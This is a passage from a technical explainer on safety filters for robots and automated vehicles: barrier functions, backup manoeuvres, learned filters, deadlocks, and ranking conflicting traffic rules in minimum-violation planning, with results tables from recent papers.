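This example assumes that the cart can change speed instantly. A cart travelling at 2 m/s that can slow by only 1 m/s every second cannot immediately drop to 0.35 m/s, so its h would have to include the braking distance. Steering causes another problem. In *BubbleCBF* (2026), a filter based only on distance could slow a robot but not steer it away from obstacles, because steering doesn't immediately change the distance and so doesn't appear in the filter's condition.

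Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, combine a correction of this kind with a planner that samples many sequences of actions. They tested it on four simulated Mars rover missions with STL requirements, in 20 trials each. With realistic limits on the motors, every completed trial satisfied its requirement. A basic planner that only penalised violations never satisfied the requirement on two of the missions. In one trial, no available action met the barrier condition, and the planner stopped and reported this. The correction treats h as a straight line over each step, so the proof for the exact condition doesn't cover it. On the hardest mission, planning took about 18 seconds for 10 seconds of driving.

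### Keeping a way out

A backup check simulates the proposed action followed by a manoeuvre that is known to be safe, such as braking to a stop. If the manoeuvre would still work, the vehicle may take the action. If not, the vehicle starts the manoeuvre now, which the previous check showed to be safe.

For example, a cart that drives at 1 m/s and can slow by 1 m/s every second needs 0.5 m to stop. If it is 2 m from an obstacle, it can drive for another second and still stop 0.5 m away, so the filter permits this. If it is 1.5 m away, driving for another second would make it touch the obstacle as it stopped, so the filter brakes at once and the cart stops 1 m away.

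The check requires a reliable manoeuvre and an accurate prediction of it, but not a formula for the safe states. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) uses backup checks for teams that mix different types of robot. Each new type needs a backup manoeuvre that ends within a known time. The guarantee covers the instants at which the controller acts, but not the motion in between.

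### Keeping enough budget to get back

For a battery, the equivalent of braking is a return to a charger. Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints*, developed a filter for any resource that a vehicle uses up as it travels and can renew in certain places. It works in four steps, which it repeats as the vehicle discovers more of its surroundings:

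1. Take the goal controller's plan and consider following it for various lengths of time before turning back.
2. For each length, add the cheapest known safe route from there to a place of renewal.
3. Discard any combination that enters unexplored or unsafe space or exceeds the budget.
4. Commit to the remaining combination that follows the goal plan for longest. If none remains, keep the previous commitment.

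Suppose the cart has 20 units of energy and uses 4 for each move away from the charger or back. Two moves each way would use 16 units, but three would use 24, so the cart commits to two moves out. After the first, it has 16 units left and detects another charger. Two more moves towards the goal and a 6-unit trip to the new charger would use 14 units, so the cart can now go one move further than planned.

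The software finds the return routes by growing branching paths outwards from each place of renewal. Every point on a branch then has a route back, and the routes improve as the software adds points.

The safety proof is by induction. The vehicle always has a committed plan that ends in a place where it can safely stay and renew its resource budget, and it replaces this plan only with another of the same kind. The proof assumes that the vehicle starts with such a plan, follows its plans exactly and uses the resource at a known rate. It also assumes that places the vehicle has identified as safe stay safe.

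Cherenson and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated fixed-wing drone without satellite navigation. The limited resource was position accuracy. The drone's position error grew by 3 cm for every metre flown and reset to zero when the drone saw a landmark. The drone also had to keep at least eight visual features in view without knowing their locations beforehand.

With an error budget of 9 m, enough for 300 m of flight between landmarks, the drone reached the goal. It first turned back to the start several times, mapping more ground on each trip, until it could safely use a landmark halfway across. With a budget of 5 m, enough for about 167 m of flight, the drone could not reach the goal. It kept flying out and turning back indefinitely, without breaking either requirement. These are two demonstrations on one map, so they don't show how often the method succeeds.

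### When the filter is learned

Engineers can't always calculate which states are safe, especially for a vehicle that works from camera images. They can instead train a neural network to estimate a safety value for each action, and train a backup controller to keep that value high. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the Car robot from Safety-Gymnasium to compare two filters built on such networks. One relied on the estimated value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the learned backup, and accepted the action only if the simulated car stopped safely.

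The second filter had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The first had some, but fewer than two training methods without a filter. Both filters used learned networks, but the simulation detected the backup controller's mistakes before the car acted on them, so the guarantee depends on the simulation and on a stopped car being safe, not on the networks' accuracy.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) keeps the estimated value but adjusts for its errors. An ordinary learned filter switches to the backup when the value falls below a fixed threshold. The paper's filter, ACoFi, compares each prediction with a better estimate one step later and records how much too high the prediction was. It then adds an allowance to the threshold, based on a percentile of these past errors.

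Suppose the basic threshold is 0.1 and the network rates an action at 0.5. If the allowance is 0.3, the threshold is about 0.4 (the exact value includes a small correction) and the action passes. If recent predictions have been worse and the allowance is 0.6, the threshold is about 0.7 and the vehicle switches to the backup. In the main setting, the designer accepts an error above the allowance in 20% of steps. Each such error raises the percentile by 4 points, and every other step lowers it by 1 point.

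In the first test, a simple car drove at constant speed past two obstacles and had to reach a goal five times. The researchers then varied its speed and steering at random, a condition not included in the network's training. The table gives the share of steps that counted as unsafe, averaged over 16 runs.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
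| Varying speed | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Varying steering | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Both varying | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Every car reached the goal all five times, so the filters hardly hindered the cars in this test. The second test, SafetyCarGoal2, was much harder. The car had to reach a series of goals among fixed and movable obstacles, using only images. Each figure is an average over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, and the percentages are the error rates the designer accepts.

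| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps using the backup | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, 40% | 44 | 416 | 1.32 |
| ACoFi, 20% | 36 | 424 | 1.20 |
| ACoFi, 10% | 20 | 463 | 0.80 |

At the 20% setting, ACoFi had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold and reached about as many goals. But with either filter, the car reached about 80% fewer goals than it did without a filter. Huriot and colleagues chose the fixed threshold to balance safety and arrival, so the comparison doesn't show how a stricter fixed threshold would have done.

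"Unsafe" in both tables means that the network itself gave the state a low safety value. The figures do not count collisions, and they leave out any danger the network fails to detect. ACoFi's guarantee has the same weakness. It limits how often, over a long run, the safety value turns out worse than the allowance covers. It doesn't ensure that any particular step is safe or that the backup works.

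*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a filter that learns how the vehicle moves instead of what is safe. Its model predicts a region of likely states for each future step, and the region is larger where there is little data. An action passes if every region stays clear of danger while the backup controller brings the vehicle back to a known safe set. Each check allows a small chance of failure, which adds up over the drive. If that chance is one in 10,000 per step, the vehicle is guaranteed at least a 90% chance of staying safe for all 1,000 steps of a 1,000-step drive.

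In tests on ten tasks, the shielded controller was safe in every evaluation by the end of training. The table shows the average return and the share of safe runs for the four tasks in which a vehicle drives to a target while avoiding obstacles or other forbidden areas.

| Task | With the shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.2, 100% safe | 32.5, 100% safe | 32.9, 100% safe |
| 2 | 22.9, 100% safe | 15.3, 94% safe | 34.2, 0% safe |
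| 3 | 4.7, 100% safe | 8.6, 90% safe | 33.4, 15% safe |
| 4 | 15.5, 100% safe | 8.6, 92% safe | 33.4, 0% safe |

On the last three tasks, PPO-Lagrangian's controllers achieved much higher returns but almost always broke the safety rule, so their returns don't show what a safe controller could achieve.

The shielded vehicles broke their safety requirements early in training, while the model was still inaccurate. The safety guarantee holds only once the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. It also requires a backup controller and a safe set supplied in advance, and it assumes that the predicted states follow a normal distribution. On the obstacle tasks, predictions twelve or more steps ahead failed the researchers' statistical test of this assumption, although the deviations were small.

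### Needless interventions and standstill

A perfect filter would change an action only if the action would take the vehicle out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. Real filters usually work with a smaller set, so they also change some harmless actions. On a one-legged hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli's shield intervened at every step. The robot got a perfect score for not falling over, but the learned controller never controlled it. They attribute this kind of result to the quality of the backup controller and the small size of the safe set it can maintain. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) likewise notes that a larger certified set can make a filter less cautious, but adds that the barrier's settings also matter.

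The filter can also intervene repeatedly. If the goal controller doesn't account for the filter, it may keep proposing the same unsafe action, making the vehicle jerk back and forth between the controller's action and the filter's correction.

The filter can permanently stop the cart before it reaches the goal. Suppose the loading point is directly behind the obstacle and the goal controller always drives straight towards the loading point. At 0.5 m from the obstacle, h is zero, so the filter removes all motion towards the obstacle. The proposal has no sideways part, so the cart stops. The next proposal is the same, so the cart stays there.

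*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens if and only if the vehicle is at the edge of the safe set and its motion under the goal controller is exactly opposite to the filter's correction. For the cart, the proposed velocity must point straight at the obstacle.

For motion in a plane around an obstacle of limited size, they prove under some technical conditions that the number of these points is odd, so there is at least one. Intuitively, the cart passes the obstacle on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others, and from somewhere in between it does neither. If there is only one point, it is unstable, and a small sideways push gets the cart moving again. If there are three, one of them is stable and attracts vehicles from a region around it. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function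 based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, found that stable points can occur even with simple linear motion and one convex obstacle. Mestres and colleagues show that, for one obstacle with a hollow in it, a trap exists whatever goal controller the engineer chooses.

### Remedies and their limits

Oh and colleagues propose training the goal controller with the filter on. They prove that, with a perfect filter, the best controller for the filtered vehicle performs as well as the best controller that is always safe. The filter leaves every safe action available, so the controller can learn to steer around an obstacle instead of pushing against it. In their tests, controllers trained this way had returns at least as high as those of controllers trained by the two methods without a filter.

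This does not recover what an overcautious filter forbids. Exact methods for computing a perfect filter become impractical beyond about six continuous quantities, so Oh and colleagues used approximations. Their goal task also had a fixed goal and four fixed pillars, which makes it easier than SafetyCarGoal2. Huriot and colleagues trained their goal controller without a filter, which may explain part of its large loss. A controller trained with a filter may also depend on it. When Goodall and Belardinelli switched off their shield after training, the learned controller was unsafe.

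Other remedies change the filter. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) modifies controllers that combine the barrier with a condition for approaching the goal. The modification removes every unwanted stopping point inside the safe set but only one type on its edge. Relaxing the safety condition can free a stuck vehicle, but according to *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024), one such method may let a vehicle at the edge leave the safe set.

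*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a learned method that keeps adjusting how quickly h may shrink, to reduce the time spent stuck. This may help a vehicle that is merely slow, but in the setting that Mestres and colleagues study, changing this limit does not move the stopping points.

A route planner that looks beyond the nearest obstacle addresses deadlocks more directly. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations* (2026) calls deadlocks inevitable for its method, which uses only local information, and recommends using the method alongside such a planner. For the cart, the planner would propose a path around the obstacle, and the filter would only have to correct small errors.

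Two carts that meet in a narrow aisle can also block each other. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou, 2026) gives each robot a preference for how much it yields to each of the others. The paper proves that deadlock cannot occur if these preferences and the goal controllers meet certain conditions. This guarantee requires the robots to keep a larger safety margin, partly because their brakes have limits.

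## What should the vehicle do when it cannot satisfy every requirement?

Singapore's driving handbooks, as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out, advise drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and forbid them to cross a solid double white line. If a van breaks down in a narrow lane beside such a line, an automated car can't pass it without breaking one of these rules. The car can obey both by stopping behind the van, but then it doesn't reach its destination.

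Suppose the car could stay within the line and pass with a gap of 40 cm, or cross the line by 60 cm and leave a full metre. It could also wait for a tow truck, which will take 40 minutes.

| Manoeuvre | Gap too small by (cm) | Over the line by (cm) | Late by (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the tow truck | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Squeeze past | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 60 | 0 |

A specification that joins the three rules with "and" is false for every manoeuvre, so it gives no reason to prefer one manoeuvre over another. Ranking the manoeuvres by robustness hardly helps, because the order depends on the units chosen for distance and time.

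Minimum-violation planning looks for the manoeuvre that breaks the requirements least. The designer has to decide how to measure each breach and how to compare breaches of different requirements.

### Weights, strict orders and partial orders

The most common method is to give each rule a weight, add up the weighted breaches for each option and choose the option with the lowest total. Suppose the designer assigns 5 penalty points per centimetre of missing gap, 3 per centimetre over the line and 10 per minute of lateness. Waiting then gets 400 points, squeezing past 300 and crossing the line 180, so the car crosses the line.

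That may be a sensible choice, but the same weights can produce a terrible one. If oncoming traffic prevents the car from crossing the line and the tow truck will take 51 minutes, the penalty for waiting is 510. The penalty for scraping along the van, leaving no gap, is only 500. A long enough delay can outweigh a breach of any rule, however important the designer thinks it is. As with fixed penalties in training, weights that suit one situation may not suit another.

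A strict, or lexicographic, order prevents this. The planner keeps only the manoeuvres that do best on the most important rule, then compares those on the next rule, and so on. If the order is gap, line, arrival, the gap rule eliminates squeezing past and the line rule eliminates crossing, so the car waits however long the tow truck takes. If arrival ranks above the line rule, the car crosses the line.

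A partial order can leave some pairs of rules unranked. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced a format that allows this, called a rulebook, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, and used it on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule in a rulebook has a measure of violation. Suppose the gap rule ranks above the other two, but nobody has ranked the line rule against arrival. This still rules out squeezing past. Waiting is better for the line rule and crossing is better for arrival, so the rulebook ranks neither above the other. This avoids inventing a priority that nobody has agreed on, but the car still has to act, so the designer needs another way to choose.

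### How bad is a breach?

Even with a fixed order, the result depends on how the designer measures each breach. Suppose the car may cross the line, and the planner considers three paths that all leave the van enough room. The planning window is ten seconds, with one sample per second.

| Path | Distance over the line in each second (cm) | Worst breach (cm) | Seconds over the line | Sum (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
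| Fast and wide | 60, 90, 60, then back in lane | 90 | 3 | 210 |
| Slow and close | 60 for eight seconds, then back in lane | 60 | 8 | 480 |
| No return | 60, then 90 for nine seconds | 90 | 10 | 870 |

If the paths are ranked by their worst breach, the slow path is best, and the fast path ties with the one that never returns to the lane. The fast path is best if they are ranked by the duration or sum of their breaches.

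ScenicRules, the benchmark from Chang and colleagues, normally scores clearance by the worst breach. It scores lane keeping by the number of time steps the car spends outside the lane, and driving on the wrong side by the area of the car over the line, summed over time.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, combine the depth and duration of a breach in one measure for each basic condition, such as being inside the lane. The designer sets the relative weight of the two. Increasing the weight on duration shifts the preference from shallow breaches to short ones.

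One simulation compared several measures in a scenario where the car had to move aside for an ambulance. With a measure based only on duration, the car drove off the road and didn't come back, probably because plans that brought it partway back scored no better than plans that left it outside. With the combined measure, it returned to its lane quickly. This is only one scenario, but it shows that a poor measure can cause bad behavior even when the requirements are in a reasonable order of priority.

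### Planning with a strict order

A strict order of rules can be too sensitive to small differences. In a two-rule example from Halder and colleagues, one plan has breaches of 3.005 and 100, and the other has breaches of 3.006 and 2. The first plan ranks higher because its breach of the more important rule is smaller by 0.001. Their planner therefore sorts breaches into levels and treats breaches on the same level as equal.

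In one example, a car approaching a broken-down vehicle has three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions, make progress, and stay in lane. Collisions have levels 0 and 1, progress 0 to 6, and lane keeping 0 to 3. The planner multiplies these levels by 32, 4 and 1 respectively, then adds the results.

| Plan | Collision level | Progress level | Lane level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
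| Pass and fail to return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The worst lane breach adds 3, less than a one-level progress breach. The worst progress and lane breaches together add 27, less than a collision. When the number of levels is limited, a weighted sum therefore gives the same ranking as a strict order if its weights are far enough apart.

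The levels don't remove all of the sensitivity, because level 0 is reserved for full compliance. If the gap rule ranks first and the only way past the van leaves 99 cm, a car that can wait will still wait.

A single score also saves computing time. The usual method solves one optimisation problem per rule, and each solution restricts the next problem. The new planner instead samples many sequences of steering and acceleration, scores the resulting paths, and samples again around the better ones.

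Halder and colleagues tested both methods with 12 ranked rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios. The rule-by-rule method took 4.9 seconds on average and found no acceptable plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. The single-score method took 0.38 seconds, and its plans were about as good in the scenarios where both methods worked. Its scores were equal to or lower than those of five other search algorithms in 74% to 93% of scenarios.

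In the driving simulations, the car follows each plan for only 0.2 seconds before it needs a new one. The planner takes 0.38 seconds to produce each plan on a powerful workstation, so it isn't yet fast enough to drive a real car at that rate. The comparisons also use the planner's own score, so they show that the search works well, but not that the 12 rules are in a good order.

Because these plans break rules on purpose, Halder and colleagues recommend that a safety operator or an automatic checker approve each one. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

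### Testing against ranked rules

ScenicRules has 19 rules. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to rank them, if partial orders count, so Chang and colleagues rank groups of rules instead. Their baseline order is:

1. Rules that directly affect people's safety, such as avoiding collisions.
2. Rules about the road layout, such as staying on the correct side.
3. Rules that make traffic safer and smoother, such as keeping clear of other vehicles.
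4. Rules that make the car's behaviour predictable.
5. Precautions against risks that may develop later.
6. Progress towards the goal, and passenger comfort.

The benchmark contains 200 common traffic scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California, all written in Scenic. The common scenarios have two other cars, and half of them also have a pedestrian. Software chose the 200 common scenarios from several thousand combinations so that every combination left out would be similar to one included.

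Chang and colleagues tested two controllers, a hand-written one that follows a given path and one trained with PPO. For each scenario, a search algorithm ran 30 simulations to look for failures. The severity score runs from 0 (no rule broken) to 1 (every rule broken), and breaking one rule always raises the score more than breaking all the lower-ranked rules combined.

| Scenarios | Controller | Runs that broke a rule | Average severity |
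|---|---|---|---|
| Common, cars only | Hand-written | 76.6% | 0.127 |
| Common, cars only | Trained | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | Hand-written | 86.4% | 0.124 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | Trained | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, cars only | Hand-written | 99.3% | 0.470 |
| Near-accident, cars only | Trained | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Hand-written | 98.0% | 0.265 |
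| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | Trained | 92.7% | 0.105 |

In the common scenarios with cars only, the trained controller broke rules in many more runs, but the average severity was almost the same. Its extra breaches were probably mostly of less important rules. In the near-accidents, both controllers broke at least one rule in nearly every run, but the average severity for the trained one was about half as high or less. A pass/fail check on whether a run satisfied every rule would not have shown these differences in severity.

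The severity score depends on which rules a run broke, not on how badly it broke them. The search was designed to find failures, so the percentages don't estimate how often these controllers fail in ordinary traffic. Both controllers are simple, so the results provide little evidence about commercial driving software.

The baseline order's 81% agreement with human judgements is close to the practical limit, since a typical person agreed with the group's overall preference only about 84% of the time. But the comparison left out progress and comfort because of limitations in the data, so it provides no evidence that arrival belongs near the bottom of the order.

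Agreement rose to about 86% when software chose a separate order for each traffic scenario, though some of this gain may come from fitting the orders to the same judgements used to score them. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. Swerving to give them more room ranked higher under the baseline order, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the breach.

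### When the outcome is uncertain

The table for the van assumes that the designer knows the outcome of each manoeuvre. But an oncoming driver may slow down to let the car past or keep going. *Efficient Hybrid Hard--Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) notes that planning only for the likelier response can be unsafe, while planning for the worst case can limit progress unnecessarily. It proposes a planner that combines hard constraints with penalties.

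A strict order of rules makes the car even more cautious when outcomes are uncertain. If the top rule is to minimise the chance of a collision, and crossing the line carries a one-in-a-million risk while waiting carries none, the car will always wait. A designer can avoid this by treating all risks below some threshold as equal, but then has to choose the threshold.

Wongpiromsarn (2026) compares plans by the range of responses each might cause, since an oncoming driver may react differently to a car that edges out than to one that stays put. The method allows both ranked and unranked rules. It also provably avoids cycles in which plan A is better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

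Relaxing a rule can also affect other road users. For example, an oncoming driver may have to brake if the car crosses the line. In *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, Wu and Lyu (2026) criticise methods that relax requirements with only the car's own objectives in mind. When no plan meets the requirements, their planner explicitly compares the trade-offs between road users. In two simulated driving scenarios, it recovered workable plans and the car behaved safely.

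### Who sets the order, and where does arrival belong?

Censi and colleagues list law, ethics and local culture among the sources of a self-driving car's objectives. These sources can conflict, so someone has to rank them. Manufacturers already do this, whether or not they publish their rankings. Chang and colleagues describe a Waymo car that swerved towards the oncoming lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider, which fits their baseline order. They also describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which reversed the baseline order by putting comfort above staying on the correct side. If manufacturers published their rankings, regulators could object to a priority before seeing it on the road.

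The main argument for ranking arrival last is that being late usually does much less harm than breaking a safety rule. In a strict order, any rule ranked below arrival can be broken for even a small gain in arrival time, so if clearance ranked below arrival, the car could pass very close to a cyclist to save one second. The car still has a reason to drive when arrival ranks last, because it picks the plan that makes the most progress when several plans obey all the other rules equally well.

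When every way forward breaks some minor rule, a strict order that ranks arrival last keeps a stationary vehicle where it is, like the parked cart, because standing still obeys most rules. Halder and colleagues use two orders that should lead to different behavior behind a broken-down vehicle. In their three-rule example, progress ranks above lane keeping, so the car passes the vehicle. In their 12-rule order, lane keeping is sixth and keeping to the schedule is last. The tenth rule, against holding up traffic, doesn't apply when a slow vehicle is ahead in the same lane. Under that order, a car that would have to leave its lane to pass should stay behind the broken-down vehicle indefinitely.

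Stopping can be unsafe. The Waymo taxis that ran out of charge in San Francisco blocked other traffic, and a driver who doesn't expect a stationary car may run into it. Chang and colleagues warn that hesitation at a busy junction can confuse other road users and create danger. They suggest giving predictable behaviour a higher priority at such junctions, and ranking progress above the road-layout rules for an ambulance on duty.

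It makes more sense to rank the two harms of stopping separately than to move arrival up for every vehicle, which would treat a passenger's impatience like an emergency. Lateness mostly affects the passenger and can stay near the bottom. Obstructing a traffic lane affects other people, so it should have its own rule, which ranks above minor rules about lane position and still applies when a broken-down vehicle is ahead. In the van example, that rule would rank below the one-metre gap and above the solid line. The car would then cross the line once the oncoming lane was clear, but it would not pass with a gap of less than one metre.
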